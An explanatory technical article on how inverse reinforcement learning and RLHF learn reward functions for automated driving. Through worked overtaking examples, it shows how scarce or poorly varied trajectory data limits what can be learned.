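# Scarce trajectory data as a limit on learning human preferences, in driving and similar domains

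## Trajectories, rewards and two ways of learning what people prefer

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two families of methods for inferring what people want from records of behaviour. Both grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. An engineer usually writes the scoring rule, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it, so IRL and RLHF try to infer it from people. IRL uses examples of someone doing the task, while RLHF uses judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces RLHF to problems that are hard to specify, and notes that its early applications were often in control tasks, before ChatGPT made the technique famous.

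Both families need behaviour to learn from. A chatbot can produce more on request, but collecting it from a car means driving, which takes time and money and can injure people. A useful record would also have to include driving that nobody wants to do on purpose. Much the same is true of dosing insulin and setting pandemic lockdown rules. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) study both alongside motorway driving in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*.

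### A car behind a slower truck

Suppose an automated car has come up behind a truck on a motorway. Another car is approaching from behind in the overtaking lane. The automated car can wait or overtake.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the positions and speeds of the three vehicles, the lanes and perhaps the rain. An *action* is what the car does at a given moment, here either holding its place or pulling out. A *transition* is the change from one state to the next after an action. It is partly random, since the driver coming up behind may or may not brake. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for each state, such as "pull out whenever the overtaking lane is clear for 60 metres back". A *rollout* is a run of a policy on a real road, in a simulator or in a learned model of traffic. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states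 and actions, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and a *segment* is a short piece of one. Every rollout yields a trajectory, but trajectories can also come from other sources, such as a human driver's journey logged by the car's sensors.

*Advanced planning for autonomous vehicles using reinforcement learning* (You, Lu and colleagues, 2019) models highway traffic as a decision problem of this form, with overtaking and tailgating among the behaviours of interest.

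### The missing reward

A complete decision problem of this kind, which the field calls a Markov decision process, has one more component. The *reward function* R assigns a number to each step. In the undiscounted form that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use, the rewards along a trajectory add up to its score:

G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

A policy's score is the average of G over the trajectories it produces. All policies can be ranked by this score, and training searches for the highest-ranked one.

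*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the notation MDP\R for a decision problem without its reward, R. The problem still includes all the facts about the road, such as which manoeuvres are possible, how fast the car accelerates and how often other drivers give way. But it gives no basis for calling overtaking better or worse than waiting.

The missing reward function is hard to write by hand because it needs an exact weight for every consideration. Abbeel and Ng listed what a motorway driver weighs: keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and further still from pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Both could drive competently, but neither believed they could specify those weights with confidence.

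Knox and colleagues, writing seventeen years later, found the task no easier. Their list of what matters in a drive also includes fuel, wear on the vehicle, the law, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. The people whose interests count vary with the region and the vehicle, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a good driving reward also depends on the weather and the driving environment. Knox and colleagues also found no rigorous method for telling whether one reward function serves those people better than another. Much of the value of a journey comes only at its end, so designers are tempted to add small rewards along the way, for keeping to the centre of the lane or for not changing lanes. These rewards can discourage good driving when the situation calls for a swerve.

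Even progress towards the destination is hard to reward properly. If the reward is the fraction of the route covered, a car that always stops halfway scores the same, on average, as one that completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second car.

Published reward functions support this concern. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on reinforcement learning for driving. For nine of them, they could estimate the scores of a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway and of a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions give the drive that crashes the higher score. All eight papers that explain how the reward was designed report tuning it by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. The sample is small and consists of research prototypes, but specialists wrote these functions, and most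 of them still get a very easy comparison wrong.

### From a trajectory to a score

Attempts to recover a reward function often begin by restricting what it could look like. A *reward feature* is a measurable quantity, such as speed or the distance to the car ahead, that the reward function weighs. If the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, w · φ, then the weights come outside the sum over steps, and the score of a whole trajectory depends only on its feature totals:

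G(τ) = w · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) = Σ φ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

A record with thousands of entries shrinks to one number per feature. (Abbeel and Ng discount later steps slightly and average over a policy's trajectories, which leaves the logic unchanged.)

The overtaking case needs only two features. *Speed gained* is the car's speed minus the truck's, in metres per second. *Distance kept* is the gap in metres to the nearest vehicle in the car's own lane, capped at 30. Both are recorded once a second for 20 seconds and added up. If the car waits 30 metres behind the truck, the totals are 0 for speed gained and 600 for distance kept. If it overtakes, it averages 5 metres per second more than the truck but spends much of the time close to the car behind it, with an average gap of 18 metres, so the totals are 100 and 360. These figures are invented, but real applications use the same arithmetic.

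| | Speed gained, total | Distance kept, total | Score with weights 1 and 0.2 | Score with weights 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 600 | 120 | 300 |
| Overtake | 100 | 360 | 172 | 280 |

Overtaking scores higher with the lighter weight on distance, and waiting scores higher with the heavier one. The two score equally when 100w₁ = 240w₂, that is, when a unit of speed counts 2.4 times as much as a unit of distance. Doubling both weights changes no choice, so learning what a person wants from this car means finding one ratio. The motorway task of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues has the same structure on a larger scale. One of its two target rewards trades the mean speed of all vehicles against safe distances, and the other counts only mean speed.

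Reducing a trajectory to totals can hide important differences. A car that keeps 30 metres for twelve seconds and then spends eight seconds in contact with another vehicle also has a distance total of 360, the same as the overtake in the table. Better features can fix this. Abbeel and Ng split the distance to the nearest car into ten features, one per car length, so that a distance of zero, a collision, could have its own weight. But no choice of weights helps when the features leave out something people care about. Knox and colleagues also point out that a weighted sum may be the wrong form, for example if a trip counts as a success only when the car both arrives and avoids a collision.

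Even so, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes the linear form as standard in preference-based work and widely used because it is tractable. If the true reward is linear in the chosen features, a relatively small number of comparisons is also enough, in principle, to generalise to all trajectories, according to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The main alternative is a neural network that computes a reward directly from what the agent observes and does, without hand-made features.

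### Showing and choosing

A *demonstration* is a trajectory, produced by a person or other expert, that the learner treats as an example of wanted behaviour. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the only evidence for each style was that single trajectory of 1,200 recorded steps. One style was to hit as many other cars as possible, and the learned policy reproduced it as it did the others. A demonstration records what the demonstrator did, but the judgment that it is an example of good driving has to come from outside the data.

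A comparison is a judgement about which of two trajectories, or two segments, is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which they preferred. People could also call the clips equal or impossible to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. In one experiment, the researchers trained a car in the racing game Enduro to keep level with other cars, rather than pass them as a player normally tries to do. Training took roughly 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. The car stayed almost exactly even with moving traffic for a substantial part of each episode, though changes in the background disrupted this.

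To compare trajectories, people need only recognise good behaviour, not perform it. This helps with the kind of robots Christiano and colleagues had in mind, those with many joints and a very non-human build, which nobody can easily steer by hand. But a person comparing two trajectories supplies only a judgement, so the trajectories must come from somewhere else, whereas a demonstrator supplies both the behaviour and the implied judgement.

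If a driver in the overtaking case waits behind the truck, and she chose the option she values more, her ratio of speed to distance is below 2.4. A passenger who watches recordings of both manoeuvres and prefers the wait gives the same bound. Narrowing the range further requires a different trade-off. If the overtaking lane is nearly empty, the overtake keeps a distance total of 500 and the break-even ratio falls to 1. Someone who waits in the first situation and overtakes in the second has a ratio between 1 and 2.4.

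Asking a thousand more people about the original pair would help much less. The Bradley-Terry model ties the probability of a preference to the difference in score, so if everyone shares the same weights, we can infer the size of that difference from the split of votes. But this still gives only one equation for two unknown weights. A second equation requires a second pair of trajectories with a different balance of speed and distance.

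### What can run short

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the usual RLHF procedure into four phases. The current policy collects trajectories, a labeller compares pairs of segments from them, an algorithm fits a reward function to the answers, and the policy trains on that reward before the cycle repeats. The procedure therefore needs recorded trajectories, human labels and *fresh rollouts*, which are trajectories the policy produces during training. Any of these can be the bottleneck, and which one is scarce varies by setting.

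Christiano and colleagues designed their method for settings in which labels are the scarce resource. They observed that letting a program interact with its environment is often "radically cheaper" than asking a person, and their method needed human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the interactions. For an Atari game, they estimated that a training run cost about $25 in computing and that the labour for 5,000 labels cost about $36. Language models fit this description well. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) define the state as the text so far, the action as the next word or word fragment, and the transition as adding it to the end. A computer can carry out that transition exactly, so a fresh rollout requires only computation.

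Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe domains, such as driving, where running a policy is expensive or risky. Useful comparisons in these domains need varied trajectories, including bad ones, that are unsafe to collect in large numbers. A good enough simulator would help, but building one often takes a great deal of real-world data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose asking people for preferences over imagined trajectories, which are feature totals made up for the purpose and not taken from any drive.

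A large archive does not solve the problem either. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts researchers who own a simulator, and can generate millions of trajectories at negligible marginal cost, with analysts who receive a fixed log and cannot change the decisions that produced it. Sun and van der Schaar note that a learner confined to such a log cannot explore behaviour absent from it. For example, a million recordings of drivers waiting behind trucks contain no overtaking to compare with the waiting. If a policy trained on that log starts pulling out into gaps of 15 metres, the log cannot show how the drivers behind would respond, so someone has to run the policy on a road or in a simulator to find out.

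"Scarce trajectory data" means a shortage of recorded trajectories or of fresh rollouts. A shortage of labels is a separate problem, with remedies such as hiring more annotators or choosing better questions. A company could have a vast fleet log and many annotators and still be unable to run an untried policy in traffic to collect fresh rollouts. The dispute over driving and similar domains is about when trajectories and rollouts, rather than labels, limit what a machine can learn about people's preferences.

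## How inverse reinforcement learning depends on recorded demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes every reward function under which a given policy is optimal and gives three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of the three assume that the learner knows the expert's entire policy, which for a driver would mean knowing what she would do in every possible traffic situation. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, and estimates how well a policy scores by averaging over sampled runs. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this as an important first step, but not a very practical or efficient one.

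### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng made the problem easier by giving up on the true reward. They wanted a policy that scores about as well as the expert under whatever reward the expert has. With a linear reward, a policy's average score is w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the list of feature totals that the policy collects on an average drive. The learner estimates the expert's list from m demonstrations:

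μ̂_E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here γ, a number just below 1, is the discount on later steps.

Suppose the learner finds a policy whose totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's. The two scores then differ by w · (μ(π) − μ_E), which is at most ε times the length of w. Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. The length of w is then also at most 1, so the scores differ by at most ε. This holds for every permitted set of weights, so the learner doesn't need to know which set the expert has.

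To find such a policy, the algorithm starts from an arbitrary one and computes its totals. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it trains a new policy optimal for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats the search. A suitable random mixture of the collected policies has totals close to the expert's.

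Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds of inverse reinforcement learning in a driving simulator and picked a policy by inspection. One demonstrated style put avoiding collisions first and favoured the right-hand lane. The demonstrator spent about 60 per cent of the time in that lane and had no collisions, and the learned policy did almost exactly the same.

### How many demonstrations the theory asks for

Abbeel and Ng proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the expert by no more than ε if the number of demonstrations satisfies

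m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features and the logarithm is natural. The reward per step is at most 1, so no drive can score more than 1/(1 − γ). The quantity ε(1 − γ) is therefore the permitted shortfall as a share of the highest conceivable score.

The overtaking problem has two features, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a permitted shortfall of 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 4/0.01 × log 80, or about 1,750 demonstrations. With the 15 features of Abbeel and Ng's simulator, it rises to about 19,200 demonstrations, or 640 hours of driving at two minutes each. Halving the shortfall quadruples that number to about 77,000, whereas Abbeel and Ng's experiment used one demonstration per style.

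The bound is a sufficient condition, and a very loose one. Its proof lets each feature total vary across its full range and requires accuracy on every feature, including any that the driver does not care about. It also treats a drive of 1,200 recorded steps as a single sample, although the drive covers many situations. The simulator experiment had no true reward to score against, so it cannot show how loose the bound is, but Abbeel and Ng also ran a test on a grid with 64 features and a known reward. There, a few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert, whereas the formula requires about 100,000 for the same 10 per cent shortfall.

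The guarantee is also too weak for driving. If a driver cares only about avoiding collisions, a shortfall of 10 per cent permits a policy that spends a tenth of its time in collision. Tightening that to one step in ten thousand, with 15 features, raises the bound to about 19 billion demonstrations. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much driving anyone should record. It is more useful for showing that the bound depends on the number of features, not the number of states. A short list of features therefore lets IRL learn from few demonstrations. In the grid test, a learner that merely copied the expert's action in each square needed far more.

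### The second set of trajectories

The bound covers only the demonstrations the expert supplies. In each round, the algorithm must also train a policy and compute its totals, and Abbeel and Ng assumed that they could already solve the decision problem for this step. They did not use the demonstrations to learn how the world responds to an action.

Maximum entropy IRL makes this second requirement explicit. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed it for navigation and driving data, which they describe as "inherently noisy and imperfect". Instead of assuming that people always choose the best option, they assume that a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely as its score rises:

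P(τ) = exp(w · Φ(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · Φ(τ′))

The sum in Z runs over every drive τ′ that the car could have made from the same starting point. The learner looks for the weights that make the M demonstrations most probable, which means maximising

L(w) = (1/M) Σᵢ w · Φ(τᵢ) − log Z(w)

The derivative of the first term is the average of the demonstrated feature totals. The derivative of log Z is Σ P(τ′)Φ(τ′), the average totals that the model expects under the current weights. Hence

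∇L = (demonstrated totals) − (totals expected under w)

If people keep more distance than the current reward predicts, the weight on distance goes up; if they keep less, it goes down. Learning stops when the two sides agree, so this method also ends by matching feature totals. (The formula is exact when the car's actions settle what happens next. Random traffic calls for a modified version.)

Suppose the car behind the truck can only wait or overtake. Waiting has totals of 0 for speed and 600 for distance, and overtaking has totals of 100 and 360. A driver waits seven times out of ten, so her average totals are 30 and 528. If the weights start at 0.01 for speed and 0.002 for distance, waiting scores 1.2 and overtaking scores 1.72. This gives overtaking a probability of 63 per cent and makes the expected totals about 63 and 450. The gradient is roughly −33 for speed and +78 for distance, so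 the learner lowers the speed weight and raises the distance weight until the model's probability of waiting is 70 per cent.

The demonstrations supply the first term of that subtraction. The second term depends on all the drives the driver could have made, most of which she never made, and it changes whenever the weights change. On a small grid with known transitions, a computer can calculate this term exactly. In other settings, the learner needs rollouts to estimate it. IRL then requires both demonstrations and rollouts, and a fleet's log contains only the demonstrations.

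### Sampling drives at a roundabout

This second need is less serious when plausible alternatives are easier to produce. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) generates them with a motion planner. For each recorded drive, the sampler lays out collision-free paths between the same start and goal, smooths them into curves that a car can follow, and gives each path a range of speed profiles. Where two vehicles meet, it generates separate profiles for yielding and for going first. The sum over these samples approximates Z. A further step evens out the samples so that clusters of near-identical drives do not distort the probabilities.

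The recordings came from the INTERACTION dataset of real traffic. Wu and colleagues used 113 drives through one roundabout without interference from other vehicles. They also used 233 pairs of vehicles at another roundabout, where one car merged in front of or behind a car already in the roundabout. They trained on 80 of the single drives and 150 of the pairs, and tested on the rest. The reward had four features for free driving (departure from the speed limit, acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and jerk) and two more for the distance between interacting vehicles.

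On the held-out single drives, the trajectory with the highest learned reward was on average 0.21 metres from the human one. The closest rival, which approximates Z from the local shape of the reward around each demonstration, averaged 0.23 metres. For merging, the method averaged 0.066 metres, compared with 0.14 for the two best rivals. Learning took about six minutes, whereas an approach that computes a new optimal trajectory at every update took 21 to 30 hours. Wu and colleagues' sampler takes only about a minute for the whole training set because it runs once, and the learner then reweights the samples.

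A fourth method, guided cost learning, did much worse. It learns a neural network reward without hand-made features and generates new rollouts from its own policy in every round. Its error was 3.73 metres on the single drives and 46.7 metres on free driving at a site absent from the training data, where Wu and colleagues' own method had an error of 0.74 metres. They suggest that 80 and 150 examples were too few for a neural network, and that noise in the recordings may also have contributed. If so, the same data were enough to fit four or six weights but not to train a network.

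These results are stronger evidence that the method predicts human drivers than that it recovers what drivers want. Wu and colleagues also report that their reward gives the human drives the highest likelihood, but they compute that likelihood over their own sampler's drives, which may favour the method trained on them. (In the merging test, the reported wins add up to 76, but the test set has 83 pairs.) The sampler also discards every path that leads to a collision before learning starts, so the preference for a slow merge over a crash is built into the planner rather than learned.

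### Many rewards fit the same drives

As with comparisons, demonstrations of a single situation cannot determine the weights on both speed and distance, however many there are. The driver waited behind the truck seven times in ten, and under the maximum entropy model, a weight of zero on speed and 0.0035 on distance reproduces that rate, as do weights of about 0.05 on speed and 0.024 on distance.

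These two rewards disagree about the nearly empty overtaking lane, where overtaking keeps a distance total of 500. The reward that ignores speed predicts that she overtakes there 41 per cent of the time, and the other predicts 93 per cent. (In this model the overall size of the weights matters, unlike in a model where the driver always takes the better option, because larger weights make her choices more consistent.)

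The general result goes back to Ng and Russell. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate it as a recipe that generates the rewards consistent with an expert's policy. Leaving out the index for time, it is

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s, a) · [1 if the expert never takes a in s, otherwise 0]

Here V can assign any number to each state, s′ is the next state, and A is any penalty of zero or more. If V and A are both zero everywhere, the reward is also zero everywhere, and every policy is optimal, including the expert's.

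The penalty A is the more troubling part for driving. If experts never pull out into a 15-metre gap, their demonstrations show that pulling out is no better than what they did, but not whether it is slightly worse or catastrophic. The V terms add reward when the car reaches a state and subtract it when the car leaves, so they cancel over a drive and don't affect any choice, as long as traffic behaves as it did in the data. But E[V(s′)] depends on how other drivers respond, so the terms no longer cancel if the reward is used in a city where drivers give way less often.

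IRL methods use an added rule to choose among reward weights that fit the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng choose the weights with the widest margin, and maximum entropy IRL chooses those that make the demonstrations most probable. These rules add no information about the driver. Abbeel and Ng say that their theoretical guarantees apply to the resulting behaviour, not to the weights.

### What a fixed log can support

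Zhao and colleagues asked how many recorded trajectories a learner needs to recover the whole set of consistent rewards from a fixed log. Their setting has S states, A actions and drives of H steps, with no features to simplify it. The policy that produced the log may differ from the expert's, as long as the log also records what the expert would do in each state visited, or at least whether the logged action is one the expert might take.

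Their algorithm counts how often each action led to each next state, estimates the expert's policy in the same way, and then lowers the reward wherever the counts are thin. Without that last step, an overestimated reward in a rarely visited state could attract the policy trained on it. The number of trajectories that suffices, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and a smaller term, is

K ≈ H⁴ · S · C\* · log N / ε²

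where log N measures how large a family of rewards the learner has to cover, and can itself grow to about S.

C\* is the term that matters most for scarce data because it measures coverage. It is calculated by dividing how often the policy being evaluated reaches each state and action at each step by how often they appear in the log, then adding up these ratios and dividing the sum by H times S. If the policy pulls out into short gaps twenty times as often as the logged drivers did, that ratio is 20. If the logged drivers never did so, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds, however many drives the log contains. C\* is 1 when experts produced the log and the only policy being evaluated is their own.

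Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound proportional to C\*, so in the worst case no algorithm can avoid needing more data when coverage is poor. If the learner can act in the environment while consulting the expert, the number of actions replaces C\*, because the learner can visit states missing from the log. They conclude that IRL is, in this sense, not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. This is only modestly reassuring for driving, because ordinary reinforcement learning from a fixed log has the same trouble with manoeuvres the log lacks, including rare road events.

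These formulas are even less usable than Abbeel and Ng's for estimating how many actual drives are needed. With 20 steps, 1,000 states, a log of expert driving only and an error of a tenth of the highest score, the leading term improves to H³ but still comes to about 2 billion trajectories before constants and logarithms. The two-feature problem needed 1,750. Much of the difference arises because these formulas are for finding every consistent reward, instead of one policy that performs well, and because there are no features.

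### When the demonstrators disagree or err

This section has so far assumed that the demonstrations come from one expert with one reward. Wu and colleagues assume the same about their roundabout drivers, and note that the result is an average over the dataset. Koev's master's thesis at Delft, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (2026), examined what an IRL method recovers when the drivers want different things.

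Koev trained three simulated experts to cross an intersection without traffic lights. The egoistic one maximised its own progress, the altruistic one counted only its effect on other vehicles, and the prosocial one weighted the two equally. Koev then applied IQ-Learn to an equal mixture of their driving demonstrations. This method learns how good each action is in each state and derives the reward from those values. Koev also tested a version with an extra term that pulls the reward towards a social profile chosen by the designer.

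| Policy | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic expert | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Prosocial expert | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Altruistic expert | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| Learned from the mixture, no target | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Learned, egoistic target | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Learned, prosocial target | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Learned, altruistic target | 11% | 1% | 88% |

Without a target, the learned policy resembles none of the three experts. Koev finds its social profile closest to the prosocial expert's, but it arrives less than half as often. In a simpler grid version of the crossing, the untargeted policy stopped before the intersection and never crossed, even with no traffic. Depending on the target, the same demonstrations yield an assertive, a moderate or an almost stationary car. The mixture of demonstrations therefore did not determine how the car should behave towards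 others, and more drives from the same mixture would not have either. Other methods recover a separate reward for each group of drivers, but as Koev points out, someone still has to decide which reward the car should follow.

The remedy restores some of the manual work that IRL was supposed to remove, because Koev had to write both halves of the target reward by hand, including a definition of the zone in which the car affects its neighbours. The evidence is also limited. All the drivers were simulated, the car chose among three target speeds, and the experts collided in a quarter or more of their attempts, which makes them questionable examples of good driving.

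The thesis also does not show how faulty demonstrations affect the result. Koev expected that mixing a minority of hostile drives into safe ones would raise the collision rate, and planned to test this, but ran out of time. The maximum entropy model allows only for random slips, which become rarer the more reward they lose. It does not account for bad habits that drivers share. If most people in a log follow the car ahead at 15 metres out of inattention, the gradient reduces the weight on distance until the model's expected following distance is 15 metres, and a longer log makes the estimate of that wrong weight more precise. Whether drivers want a car that drives as they do is a separate question.

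## How reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on trajectories to compare

RLHF can avoid the error that IRL makes when it learns from a log of inattentive drivers. Someone who follows at 15 metres out of habit can still watch two recordings and prefer the car that keeps 30. This comparison requires both recordings, so the available trajectories must differ in ways people care about, though they don't have to show good driving. Training a policy on the resulting reward then usually takes many more trajectories, generated by the policy itself.

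### The loop and what it consumes

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues ran the steps of the RLHF cycle (rollouts, comparisons, reward fitting and policy training) at the same time. This loop is *online* because people keep labelling new rollouts as they arrive. In *offline* RLHF, people label a fixed set of trajectories once.

With 700 labels, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where each run used 5,500 human labels and 50 million steps of play. Each label compares two 25-step segments, so people saw at most 275,000 steps per run, about half a per cent of the total. At 15 steps a second, 50 million steps is roughly 930 hours of play, whereas the labelling took about five hours.

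A computer can run those 930 hours of play in about a day. A car trained the same way would have to drive for all 930 hours, and it would drive badly at first, because the first 500 comparisons in each game came from an untrained network acting at random.

The rollouts supply both the pairs that people compare and the experience the policy needs to score well. Half a per cent of the play was enough for the comparisons, but the policy trained on all of it.

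### From an answer to a change in the weights

Christiano and colleagues turned answers into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ¹ to trajectory τ²:

p = exp G(τ¹) / (exp G(τ¹) + exp G(τ²)) = σ(G(τ¹) − G(τ²)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the scores are equal, p is 50 per cent, and if the first is higher by 2, p is 88 per cent. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with a difference in points predicting who wins. (Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better.)

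The learner then looks for the reward that makes the recorded answers most probable. Let y be 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory, 0 if she preferred the second and ½ if she called them equal. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

L = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A prediction of 88 per cent adds 0.13 to the loss when it is right and 2.1 when it is wrong.

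If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the difference in score is w · ΔΦ, where ΔΦ = Φ(τ¹) − Φ(τ²) is the difference between the two trajectories' feature totals. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the derivative of log p with respect to the weights is (1 − p)ΔΦ, and that of log(1 − p) is −pΔΦ. Putting these into the loss gives the direction in which each labelled pair moves the weights:

−∇L = (y − p) · ΔΦ

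The factor y − p is the difference between the person's answer and the prediction. It sets the size of the step and whether the weights move in the direction of ΔΦ or in the opposite direction. But the step is always parallel to ΔΦ, whatever the person answers.

For the car behind the truck, subtracting the totals for waiting from those for overtaking gives a ΔΦ of (100, −240). With the same starting weights as in the IRL example, the model again gives overtaking a 63 per cent chance. If the passenger prefers waiting, y is 0. The weights then move in the direction −0.63 × (100, −240), or about (−63, +151), which lowers the weight on speed and raises the weight on distance.

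The gradient of maximum entropy IRL has the same form, but the learner subtracts the totals it expects across every drive the car could have made. With preference comparisons, the only alternatives are the two drives the person compared, so fitting the reward requires no other rollouts. However, the learner finds out only about differences between those two drives.

### A feature that never varies

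Suppose a log comes from cars whose cruise control keeps the same distance to the vehicle ahead on every drive, so the recorded drives differ in speed but not in distance. Suppose also that every recorded pair differs by (2, 0) in speed and distance, measured in larger units to keep the numbers small, and that the true weights are 1 for speed and 0.5 for distance.

Each label then moves the weights by some multiple of (2, 0). The speed weight settles near 1, with a standard error of about 0.15 after 100 labels and 0.015 after 10,000. The distance weight stays where it started. Learners often penalize large weights, as Christiano and colleagues did for their networks. In a linear model, this penalty pulls an unused weight to zero, so the learned weights are roughly (1, 0).

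Now consider a pair outside the log, in which one car gains two units of speed and gives up five units of distance:

| Difference in speed and distance | True difference in score | Learned difference in score | People who prefer the faster drive | Learned prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+2, 0), as in the log | +2 | +2 | 88% | 88% |
| (+2, −5), absent from the log | −0.5 | +2 | 38% | 88% |

The learned reward predicts every comparison in the log as well as any reward could, yet it ranks the new pair in the wrong order. The usual check is to test the reward on held-back labels, as Christiano and colleagues did with about 37 per cent of their labels for each reward network. That check would miss this error because labels held back from this log would also come from pairs that differ only in speed. Choosing the most informative pairs to ask about doesn't help either if no recorded pair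 contains the missing information.

The error also matters more than a random mistake would, because training searches for behaviour with a high learned score. Under this reward, any manoeuvre that gives up distance to gain speed scores higher, so the car learns to drive as close as it can wherever that makes it faster.

By contrast, once the speed weight is well known, 50 labels on the (+2, −5) pair would determine the distance weight to within about 0.06. In this example, only trajectories are scarce. A neural network has no separate weight for distance, but it has the same problem, because it has to extrapolate to short gaps from drives that had none.

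### Coverage in a fixed set of comparisons

Real logs are rarely this extreme. For a linear reward, whether they vary enough depends on the *comparison covariance*, the average of ΔΦ ΔΦᵀ over the recorded pairs. Its eigenvalues measure how much the paired trajectories differ in each direction. When every pair differs by (2, 0), the eigenvalues are 4 for speed and 0 for distance. If the pairs also differ in distance by 0.1 units, positive or negative, the second eigenvalue rises to 0.01. The learner can then estimate the distance weight, but it needs about 400 times as many labels to estimate it as precisely as the speed weight.

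*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) warns that small eigenvalues can make theoretical guarantees weak even when the policy that generated the data has some chance of taking every action. A driving log can therefore include every manoeuvre and still be a poor basis for estimating a particular weight.

The covariance describes how well the log determines the reward. As in IRL, the log must also cover the policy to be trained. Rawat reviews the theory for logs that record the true reward at every step. Even with those rewards, if the best policy relies on something the log never contains, no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the policy that produced the log. Preference labels cannot remove this limit, since preferences can be derived from the rewards.

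Learning from comparisons also depends on which behaviours the dataset pairs. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines a coefficient for how well a dataset covers a pair of policies. It proves offline guarantees for both Bradley-Terry preferences and a more general preference model. The usual pessimistic methods lower their estimates for whatever the data support poorly. The paper's learner instead acts greedily on its estimates, which takes less computation, but the analysis still depends on coverage.

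### What comparisons of whole drives can guarantee

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies a case close to a labelled fleet log. A fixed behaviour policy produces n pairs of complete trajectories, each H steps long. People choose the trajectory they prefer in each pair, and their choices follow a Bradley-Terry model. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1, but nobody records it.

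Their algorithm is pessimistic. It considers the reward functions and value estimates that fit both the labels and the recorded transitions, and picks a combination under which the current policy compares badly with the logged behaviour. It then improves the policy against that unfavourable estimate and repeats. The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The true reward is among the candidates that the learner considers.
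- The learner's value functions can represent, at least approximately, how well each policy does.
- Updating any of those value functions by one step, under any candidate reward, gives another function that the learner can approximately represent.

If these hold exactly and the algorithm runs for long enough, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most about

√(1 + 1/α) · H² · √(C/n)

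ignoring logarithmic factors and a further term. C is the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state at a given step and how often the log contains it. The factor α depends on how people's answers vary with the difference in score.

The use of C here helps anyone with a large log. Suppose a drive consists of 20 separate decisions between two actions, and the logged drivers choose the better action half the time. The best policy takes each better action twice as often as the log does, so C is 2. But only about one logged drive in a million gets all 20 decisions right. Ren and Xie note that analyses of preference learning often depend on coverage of whole trajectories, which in this case would give a coefficient of about a million. Under their result, the log need not contain a drive with all 20 better actions, as long as each of those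 actions appears in some drive.

This works because the score is a sum over steps. Ren and Xie also examine an objective that counts a trajectory as a success only if every step succeeds, similar to requiring that a car reach its destination without any collision. They prove that any offline learner may need a number of labelled trajectories that grows as 2ᴴ for such objectives, even when C is at most 2. With 20 steps, their formula requires more than 260,000 trajectories to get the expected shortfall below one eighth. Their proof uses success-or-failure labels, but comparisons would be no better, because a Bradley-Terry answer would be only a noisy summary of two such outcomes.

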